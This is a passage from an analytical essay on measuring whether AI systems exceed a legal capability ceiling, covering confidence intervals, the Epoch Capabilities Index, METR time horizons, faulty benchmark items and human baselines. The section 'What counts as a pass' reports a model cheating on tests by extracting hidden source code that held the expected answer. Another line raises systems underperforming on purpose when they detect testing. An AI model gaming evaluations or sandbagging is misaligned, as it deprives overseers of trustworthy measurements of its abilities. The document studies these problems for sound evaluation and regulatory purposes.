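| 50% | 22.5 | 0.21 | 7.9 points |
| 80% | 14.4 | 0.26 | 6.3 points |
| 95% | 4.3 | 0.48 | 3.4 points |
| 99% | 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.6 points |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. As a percentage score approaches 100%, it looks more precise because it has less room to vary, but the estimate of ability becomes less precise. Suppose the items all have difficulty 0 and the law sets the ceiling at an ability of 2.5. A system below the ceiling, at 1.96, would pass 38 of the 40 items on average, and a system exactly at the ceiling would pass 39. The test is least precise for systems that pass nearly every item, which are the ones a ceiling is meant to catch. At a 95% pass rate, the regulator would need about 210 such items to reduce the standard error to 0.21.

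If a system passes all 40 items, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of *θ*, because every increase in *θ* makes the result more probable. The exact interval for 40 passes out of 40 starts at 91.2%, which corresponds here to an ability of about 1.56. The test can show that the system is at least that able, but it sets no upper limit.

Harder items are a better remedy than more items. With 40 items of difficulty 2.5, the standard error for a system at the ceiling would be 0.21. The estimate for a system far above the ceiling would still be poor, but the regulator only needs to know whether the system is above it. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that giving all 1,000 questions in a test similar difficulty makes it very sensitive in a narrow range, while spreading them out gives a little sensitivity everywhere. Developers need the spread to track progress, but a regulator enforcing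 a single ceiling should mostly concentrate its items there.

An adaptive test re-estimates ability after each answer and then picks the unused item that provides the most information at that level. If all items discriminate equally well, that is the item the system has closest to a 50% chance of passing. Eight items at 50% provide as much information as 40 that the system passes 95% of the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) apply this method to language models. An adaptive test can stop once the standard error is small enough or once the verdict is clear, and the technical report for MOCCA (2022), an adaptive reading test, considers both kinds of rule. The drawback in court is that two developers' systems would face different items, so each developer could dispute the difficulty estimates for the items its own system received.

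### Borrowing strength from other results

When a test is small, a hierarchical Bayesian model can add information from related results. It treats the success rates of several tasks or systems as draws from one distribution and estimates them together, which pulls an extreme rate based on few attempts towards the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial comparing novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet, tested separate and hierarchical models for its five laboratory tasks on results left out of the fit. Based on how well the models predicted those results, it chose a hierarchical one that allowed for each participant's skill.

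*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) has a version that can be calculated by hand. If public results suggest a success rate *m*, and a system then passes *s* of *n* attempts, the estimate is (2*m* + *s*)/(2 + *n*), which counts the public results as two extra attempts. With *m* at 30%, the regulator's 24 passes out of 40 give 58.6% instead of 60%, and three passes out of three give 72% instead of 100%.

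This pull usually improves predictions, but it causes problems when testing whether a system exceeds a ceiling. A system that is far more capable than its predecessors looks at first like an ordinary system with lucky results, so the model will estimate its ability too low. A developer could also object to having its product judged partly on other companies' results. Both problems fade as the system's own results accumulate, which is a reason for regulators to limit the prior's weight to that of a set number of attempts.

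The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on this family of models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses generalised linear mixed models. These can express the log-odds of a pass as a system effect plus an item effect, with the item effects drawn from a common distribution, and the one-parameter model can be written this way. Fitting the model estimates each item's difficulty and divides the variance of the score among its sources. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do* reports that the analysis covered 22 frontier models on three well-known tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST was responding to evaluations that leave their assumptions implicit, conflate different measures of performance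 or fail to quantify uncertainty. A US agency enforcing a ceiling could cite the guidance to justify not relying on a raw percentage.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the best-known AI ability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They used the two-parameter formula with whole benchmarks in place of items:

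score = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The equation was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The error bars showed how far one value could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they were not confidence intervals.

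Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, and its *Methodology* describes the resulting 90% intervals. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The examples below come from a table Epoch published in September 2026.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
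| LLaMA-7B | 95.96 | 85.58 to 103.37 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 148.55 to 150.84 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 154.98 | 153.30 to 156.55 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 153.04 to 157.24 | 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 | 6.4 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 is nearly three times as wide as the one for GPT-5.1 because fewer benchmarks are hard enough to test it well and it is further from the anchor at 150. Epoch estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year, so the interval spans more than five months of progress. The index also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so a system that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark could get no ECI at all. That would be a problem for a law meant to cover extremely capable systems.

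Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its data haven't changed, because the fit estimates everything jointly. Ho and colleagues describe one likely cause. When a benchmark is new, almost every model does badly on it, and the fit tends to overestimate its difficulty. Once results from stronger models provide better data, the difficulty estimate changes, and so do the scores of every model that took the benchmark.

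### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability in hours. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the AI's horizon. This is an item-response model with log *t* as the difficulty, so METR bases difficulty on human working times instead of estimating it from AI results. The slope *β* varies by AI but not by task. To get an interval, METR resamples its task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts.

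The suite has 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

The enlarged suite soon had too few long tasks to measure newer models precisely. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long. That interval can't establish whether the model exceeds a ceiling set anywhere between 9 and 55 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

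*You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes METR's intervals for overlapping even when models clearly differ in ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This slightly overstates the problem, because an unlucky choice of tasks shifts both models' horizons together and leaves their order much the same. That shared error does not cancel when a model is compared with a ceiling fixed in hours. Part of it would cancel if a law set the ceiling at the level of a named older system and tested both systems on the same tasks.

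The way the curve is fitted also affects the estimate. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a term that penalised steep slopes, which METR later called a mistake. A flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, so the fit overstated the strongest models' horizons. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR then tested other choices on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 12 hours. The model sometimes fails very short tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures a probability near zero, so including them flattens the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the results were strictly better. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, almost doubled to over two hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the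 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research tasks.

METR still considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and finds that reasonable alternative fits generally stay inside its intervals. This is reassuring about the multi-year trend. But Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed a legal ceiling of 10 hours under METR's standard fit and not when only the private tasks are used.

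### When a refit moves a system across the line

Suppose a statute set the ceiling at an ECI of 155. An earlier Epoch table gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 155.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 154.7. The September table gives them 154.98 and 155.07. Re-estimation would have made the first model lawful and the second unlawful, although all four numbers are well within the margin of error.

The legal consequence depends on what the statute prohibits. If it prohibits a level of true capability, the second model was already over the ceiling when it was released, and the new fit is later evidence of that. Its developer could still argue that it was not reckless to rely on a published score below the limit. If the statute prohibits a published score above 155, the refit changes what the law forbids, and punishing the earlier release would come close to retroactive punishment. The US Constitution bars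 Congress from making conduct criminal after the fact.

A regulator could avoid most of this by freezing the scale. It would keep the item difficulties and slopes from one named calibration and estimate only the ability of each new system, so old scores would never change. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does something similar for its separate indices of mathematics and software skill, holding the benchmark parameters fixed while it refits model capability. The regulator would also have to name the anchors precisely. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the model at 150 was GPT-5 at its medium effort setting, while the current scale uses a single GPT-5 score.

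However, freezing preserves mistakes such as the one METR corrected in March. School testing bodies deal with this by comparing the old and new methods before switching. NWEA's *Pychometrik Item Parameter Estimate Comparability Study* (2021) compared the item parameters from a testing body's old and new software on real and simulated data, and used further simulations to check how accurately the new software recovered known values. A regulator could do the same and announce each new version in advance.

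The Manifold betting market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the opposite rule. It settles on the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed its method, and the person who settles it may adjust the scores if their meaning has changed. This works for a bet because nobody needs the answer until the market closes, but a developer needs it on the day of release.

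If a refit places a prohibited system under the ceiling, the authorities should probably reopen the case, because the developer was penalized for a breach that never happened. If it places a permitted system over the ceiling, they could stop further releases without punishing past ones. Neither rule helps if the authorities have already destroyed the system, as the Sanders and Casar bill provides.

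### One ability, independent items, one order of difficulty

All of these estimates assume that a single number describes ability, which is roughly true for AI models. Epoch AI found that the median rank correlation between benchmarks from different categories was 0.68, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. Ho and colleagues found that their statistical model explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. An earlier Epoch analysis had named this second pattern "Claudiness".

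For a ceiling, unusual models may matter more than typical ones. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, so a system that is expert only at breaking into networks could stay under a ceiling based on a general index. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability with four. This is more realistic but less stable, since four of its ten runs settled on a second solution. A court would then have to decide which solution to accept, and a legislature would need a limit for each ability or a rule for combining them.

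*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement. This is a serious problem for claims about the speed of progress. It matters less for judging whether an AI exceeds a ceiling, which only requires placing the AI and the ceiling in the right order, though a rule such as "at least five points above the limit" would depend on the size of the units.

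The models also assume that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one item gives no information about success on another. Items that share a source violate this assumption too, and METR gives less weight to each task from a large family. The ECI is more vulnerable to this problem. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any data. A developer or regulator who could choose how to divide the benchmarks could therefore change a score that is close to the ceiling.

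The last assumption is that items have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) raises this question for tests in different languages, but the comparison between humans and AIs matters most for a law against "superintelligence". METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, show how far the order of difficulty for an AI can differ from the order for humans. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each task had been close to 50%, as would be expected from the human times, six runs would have been all passes or all failures only about 3% of the time, so which tasks GPT-5 could do depended on something other than human working time.

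The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

A comparison with humans can go wrong even with perfect measurements. Suppose a person passes only the first half of a test's items and an AI passes only the second half. Both score 50%, so a one-parameter model gives them the same ability. Doubling the number of items in the second half would make the AI superhuman on the test, while doubling those in the first half would make it clearly inferior. The mix of items within a test can therefore decide the outcome, just as the list of domains can.

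## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

The intervals calculated so far mostly describe random error, which comes from chance differences in which tasks were selected and how each run went. Adding tasks reduces random error because it varies in direction and partly cancels out, but it does not reduce systematic error, which shifts every result the same way. For example, a grading program that rejects a certain kind of correct answer will keep doing so however many tasks testers add.

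Suppose the regulator's AI has a true success rate of 60%, above the 50% ceiling, but 20% of the tasks are broken so that no answer can pass. The expected score is then 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. With 40 tasks, the interval around that score is roughly 32% to 64%, and the test is inconclusive. With 4,000 tasks, the interval is 46.5% to 49.5%, entirely below the ceiling, so the regulator would clear an unlawful system with what looks like near certainty.

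*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that a test result depends on the method used to elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, as well as on the model itself. Changing any of these four changes the result even if the model stays the same.

The direction of each error determines which wrong verdict it makes more likely.

| Source of error | Effect | Verdict it favours |
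|---|---|---|
| Grading rejects correct work | score too low | false negative |
| Grading accepts incomplete work | score too high | false positive |
| System saw the items in training | score too high | false positive |
| Cheating counts as success | score probably too high | false positive |
| Cheating counts as failure | score possibly too low | false negative |
| Test settings hide ability | score too low | false negative |
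| System underperforms when tested | score too low | false negative |
| Human testers were unmotivated | human line too low | false positive |
| Test keeps only items that people solved | human line too high | false negative |

### Broken test items

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and checked. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch, reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. Scores rose while the rankings of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that relays Epoch's posts. Stable rankings help researchers who want to know which model is best, but they don't help a regulator with a fixed ceiling, because a correction that raises every score by the same amount could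 put several models over the limit without changing their order.

OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task programming benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required a detail missing from the task description. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it used another name.

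SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI then recommended instead, has some faults that lower scores and others that raise them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many have overly strict tests or vague instructions, but some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient testing as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%. Only about 70% of the tasks are sound by that estimate, so the top model must have passed some of the broken ones.

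A regulator who knew how common each kind of fault was could correct for it. Let *f* be the share of items that nothing can pass and *g* the share that the system passes whatever its ability. If the remaining items are typical of the class, then:

expected score = *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*) × *θ*

The regulator's score of 60% implies a *θ* of 73% if *f* is 20% and *g* is 5%, but 53% if *f* is 5% and *g* is 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *f* and *g*. It also assumes typical items, which is doubtful because OpenAI looked for faults among the problems that a strong model found hard.

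### Questions seen in training

A system that has seen a test's answers can pass items it couldn't otherwise solve. This is called contamination, and it raises *g*. SWE-bench draws on public projects, and developers often train models on such code. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the task description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention.

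Strict grading and contamination can therefore partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. They also affect systems unequally. If two AIs are equally capable but only one has seen the answers in training, that one passes the strict tests while the other fails, and a ceiling would then penalise its developer for the choice of training data.

Keeping the items secret helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, and scores models on puzzles it keeps private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the series' numbering of colours correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the numbering. The foundation thinks developers may have generated and trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not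 they meant to target the test. Such training does make a system better at these puzzles, but the score then exaggerates the wider reasoning ability they are supposed to represent, which is what a law against superintelligence would be about.

Comparing a model's results on public and private items can help detect contamination, but a gap between them doesn't prove it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a much shorter time horizon on METR's private tasks than on the full set. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation in the group of tasks that mattered most. METR suspects the model is unusually good at optimisation problems, which were common in that group.

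### What counts as a pass

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

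| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Going from the first rule to the last multiplies the estimate by more than 23. Sampling error has a much smaller effect, since the upper end of the interval under the standard rule is about 3.5 times the estimate. If the legal ceiling were 50 hours, the whole interval under the standard rule would be below it, but the estimate that counts cheating as success would be more than five times the ceiling. More runs wouldn't resolve this, because they would only narrow each interval around its own estimate.

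METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure. METR concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable way to assess risk, but a court might hesitate to rely on scores supplied by the company whose model is in dispute.

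None of the rules for scoring cheating is obviously right for a ceiling either. An AI that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it could have done the work honestly, so counting the attempt as either a failure or a success is an assumption. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Under the standard rule, frequent cheating lowers a system's measured capability, which makes the system more likely to be lawful under a ceiling. If the ceiling covers the ability to break into computers, finding an exploit in the test environment may itself be evidence of the prohibited skill.

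The best remedy is probably to fix the exploit and run the task again. Testers would have to keep the instructions the same for every system, because METR believes the exact wording can affect how often models cheat.

### Ability that the test fails to bring out

A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. Suppose a model scores 65% with a standard harness and 95% with its developer's own. If the ceiling were 80%, the choice of harness would determine whether the model was lawful. The Sanders and Casar summary covers systems that someone can "easily" modify, which would support using the higher score if better software counts as an easy modification.

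A change of harness may affect models differently. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new versions. The estimated horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 but rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of each change was chance, though METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software. A regulator could let each developer propose its own harness, but a developer subject to a ceiling has a reason to propose a weak one.

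A system may also underperform when it detects that it is being tested. Kaur argues that if it uses one such strategy for all its answers, evaluators can learn only a limited amount by adding more kinds of test.

### When the line is human performance

So far the ceiling has been a fixed number. If the law instead compares an AI with people, as the Sanders and Casar bill does, the ceiling is itself an estimate.

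The first source of error is the choice of human testers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the AI. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the human testers for METR's time horizons were instead skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

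*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the human baseline. This baseline tends to rise as more experts take part. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Under a law that set the ceiling at the best attempt, a developer could raise its own ceiling by paying for more experts.

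ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, has unusually thorough human data, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe. They tested 407 people in person and paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. Between two and ten people attempted each task in the final test. With ten people and a success rate of about 66%, the standard error for a single task is 15 percentage points, and with two people it is 33. Averaging over many tasks reduces this error, but the averaging can be done in several ways:

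- Across all the puzzles tried out, including many that were later dropped, people solved 62% of the attempts.
- On the final test they solved 66% of the attempts.
- Grouping the final results by task gives 75%.
- At least two people solved every task in the final test, which supports a claim of 100%.

An AI that scored 70% would be superhuman by the first two figures and subhuman by the other two. The choice of tasks also favours people. Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks that two or more people had at least partly solved, so the test leaves out problems that defeated humans, including any that an AI might have solved.

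Low motivation among human participants can lower the baseline the AI is compared with. The ARC-AGI-2 bonus gave people a reason to keep trying, but a few dollars may not be enough for a task that takes all day. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on how reliably humans complete tasks because it thought participants had poor incentives to finish the long ones. The post argues that comparing AI with this imperfect data is still better than using a fixed success rate of 50%. That may be right for forecasting, but in an enforcement case, a human who gave up because the pay was poor would make the AI look more capable than it is.

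METR's staff estimated 26 of the 31 human times for its long tasks. METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could plausibly take anywhere from two hours to 32. The estimates for the longest tasks in the suite are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to be listed among the longest if its time was overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

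Excluding failed human attempts probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction, making an AI's horizon look shorter. In METR's original suite, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR bases its task lengths on the successful attempts. The average therefore leaves out people who gave up or would have needed much more time, so it probably understates how long the tasks would take a typical professional.

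### The error in a lead over the human mean

Some of this uncertainty can be calculated. When a system and a group of people answer the same questions, the variance of the system's lead over the human mean is approximately:

variance of the lead = *σ*²/*n* + *s*²/*m* + *r*²/*K*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the lead across the *n* questions, *s* is that of average scores across the *m* people, and *r* is that of the system's score across *K* complete runs.

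In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) had five people and a range of AI models answer 37 questions from a detective board game, with each answer marked from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.45 over five runs, and the people averaged 1.43.

1. Scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.89, so the error from the choice of questions is 0.89/√37, or 0.15, for one score. Hard questions are hard for everyone, so part of this cancels in the lead. If the system's and the people's scores vary equally between questions and have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the lead is also 0.15.
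2. The five people scored 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80. The standard deviation of these is 0.35, and dividing by √5 gives 0.16.
3. Runs had a standard deviation of 0.08, which gives 0.04 for the average of five.
4. The square root of 0.15² + 0.16² + 0.04² is 0.22.

GPT-4.1's lead of 0.02 therefore has a 95% interval of about −0.41 to 0.45, so the test can't show whether it is above or below the human mean. GPT-5 scored 2.10, and its lead of 0.67 has an interval of about 0.24 to 1.10, which is clearly above. (With so few people, a stricter calculation would widen both intervals slightly.)

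Even with unlimited questions and runs, the standard error could not fall below 0.16, because the human mean was estimated from five people. Testing more people would lower this minimum. But if a regulator measured the human mean once and used it for every case, the error in that mean would become systematic. If the five people were unusually weak players, for example, every AI judged against them would look better than it should.

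A law that referred to top human performers would require testing far more people. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 is at the 98th percentile of human players, with an interval from the 86th to the 100th, and that GPT-4.1 is at the 53rd, with an interval from 0 to the 91st. GPT-5 clearly beats the average person on this test, but the data can't establish that it is in the top 5%.

Published benchmarks rarely include this kind of calculation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that only 16% used any statistical tests. It recommends that benchmark creators justify their sample size, report the uncertainty of their main scores and describe any human raters. A court would need the same information about the people who took the test to set the human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities,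 asks for most of this information: how the developer recruited people, what incentives they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers must also justify summarising human results with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the AI. A baseline of five people could satisfy these requirements, because they cover only disclosure.

### Putting these errors into a finding

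One option is to calculate the result under every defensible rule and report the full range. Suppose the regulator discovers that the AI exploited a bug in 6 of its 24 passes. Its score is 45% if those count as failures, 53% if the regulator discards them and 60% if they count as successes. The corresponding confidence intervals together span about 30% to 75%. Reporting the full range makes an inconclusive result more likely, but some results would still be conclusive. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed a ceiling of four hours under all three of METR's rules. With a ceiling of 50 hours, the result would depend on the rule, so the legislature or regulator should choose the rule before anyone runs the test.

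Ranges work badly when an error could take any value, as when nobody measured how long a task takes a human. Experts can instead judge how large the error is likely to be and combine it with the sampling error. If they judged that faulty items might shift the regulator's score by up to ten points either way, with every shift equally likely, the standard deviation of that error would be 10/√3, or 5.8 points. The sampling error for 24 passes out of 40 is 7.7 points. Combining the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 9.7 points, which widens the interval to 41% to 79%. With 4,000 tasks the sampling error almost disappears, but the interval would still extend more than 11 points each way. A regulator could use the combined figure to set a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the score at which it acts.

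METR did something similar for its human times, though it based the error sizes on data. From tasks with several human attempts, or with both an estimate and a measured time, it put the standard deviation at 0.78 for one timed attempt and 1.05 for one estimate, on a scale of natural logarithms. It then used a method called SIMEX:

1. Add extra random error of this kind to the task lengths, creating 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels.
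2. Recalculate the time horizon for each dataset and fit a curve that relates the horizon to the amount of added error.
3. Extend the curve backwards, past the original data, to the point where the error would be zero.

For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the exact figure because adding the same amount of error again sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A developer charged with exceeding a ten-hour ceiling would still cite the lower figure, and a regulator whose interval left out the error in human times would have no good answer.

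Auditing the test before using it is better than either kind of allowance, because it can remove the error. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro is a workable example. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated them with access to the code, and five engineers independently reviewed each one. Even good audits miss some faults. Three experts had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, but many of the remaining faults were found only once models were strong enough that their failures looked suspicious.

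Choosing which items to audit can bias the results. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked at problems that a model had often failed. This is a good way to find correct answers marked wrong, but it can't find wrong answers marked right, and correcting only the first kind of mistake raises scores. In a legal case, the prosecution would want to re-examine the AI's failures and the developer would want to re-examine its passes, and each would find real errors that helped its side. An independent auditor should therefore check every item, or a random sample, before the AI takes the test, and the regulator should keep that version of the test unchanged for the case.

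## From an uncertain score to a verdict: decision rules and their error rates

The regulator has observed 24 passes out of 40, and the ceiling is 50%. To reach a verdict, it needs a decision rule that assigns an outcome to every possible number of passes, and it should choose the rule before the test. Regulators and measurement laboratories use several such rules, some of which give opposite verdicts on this system.

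### The null hypothesis as a burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the testers keep unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Choosing the null hypothesis amounts to assigning the burden of proof to whoever wants to reject it, because the testers keep it when the data are weak.

If the regulator must prove a breach, the null hypothesis is that the system is lawful, with *θ* at or below 50%. Among lawful systems, one exactly at the ceiling is the most likely to get a high score, so the regulator calculates how often such a system would score at least as high as the tested system. The probabilities are the same as for heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin. A system at the ceiling would get 25 or more passes 7.7% of the time, and 26 or more 4.0% of the time. If the law allows at most a 5% chance of finding such a system in breach (called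 testing at the 5% level), the regulator needs at least 26 passes.

If the developer must prove compliance, the null hypothesis is that *θ* is above 50%, and the calculation is reversed. A system just over the ceiling would pass 14 or fewer tasks about 4.0% of the time, so the developer meets the burden of proof only if the system passes at most 14.

A result from 15 to 25 proves neither claim, and whoever bears the burden loses. The system with 24 passes is therefore lawful if the regulator has to prove its case and unlawful if the developer does. (Both tests put the whole 5% at one end. The exact 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which is why it still included the ceiling at 26 passes.)

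On a 40-task test, a system at the ceiling scores in this gap 92% of the time, and a system at 40% or 60% does so 68% of the time, so the burden of proof would decide most close cases. With 400 tasks, the gap shrinks to scores between 46% and 54%. It never closes completely, because a system could always differ from the ceiling by less than the test can detect.

American radiation surveyors make this choice explicitly. In a manual on surveying materials and equipment, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) distinguishes two scenarios. Under Scenario A, surveyors assume that an item is over the limit until the data show otherwise, so too few measurements make them more likely to fail a clean item. Under Scenario B, they assume that it is within the limit, so too few measurements make them more likely to pass a contaminated one. EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026),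 part of a companion manual, still tabulates the possible errors separately for the two scenarios.

A weak test therefore hurts the side that bears the burden of proof. A developer who must prove compliance has a reason to pay for a large, precise test. If the regulator must instead prove a violation, the developer benefits from a small test, so the regulator needs the power to run one that is large enough.

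### Face value, guard bands and retests

The simplest rule makes no allowance for uncertainty, so 21 passes are a breach and 20 are not. JCGM 106, a guide from a joint committee of international measurement bodies (JCGM, 2012), calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk" because both sides agree to accept the errors. If the measured value is very close to the limit, the verdict has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

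People who use this rule usually also cap the measurement uncertainty. In one of JCGM's examples, two standard errors must be no more than a third of the largest permitted error. A regulator who wanted two standard errors to be at most five percentage points would need 400 tasks.

A guard band allows for measurement uncertainty by setting the decision threshold some distance from the limit. JCGM illustrates a guard band above the limit with speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. A guard band below the limit would protect the public instead of the driver. The default rule in ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, accepts a part only if its measurement is at least two standard errors inside the limit, which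 keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a part to at most 2.3%.

On the 40-task test, the standard error at the ceiling is 7.9 points. A normally distributed score lands more than 1.645 standard errors above its mean 5% of the time, so the guard band is 1.645 times 7.9, or 13 points. Adding the band to the ceiling puts the line at 63%, which takes at least 26 passes to reach, and subtracting it puts the line at 37%, which requires 14 passes or fewer. These are the same thresholds as before, so a guard band sets the burden of proof as a distance from the ceiling.

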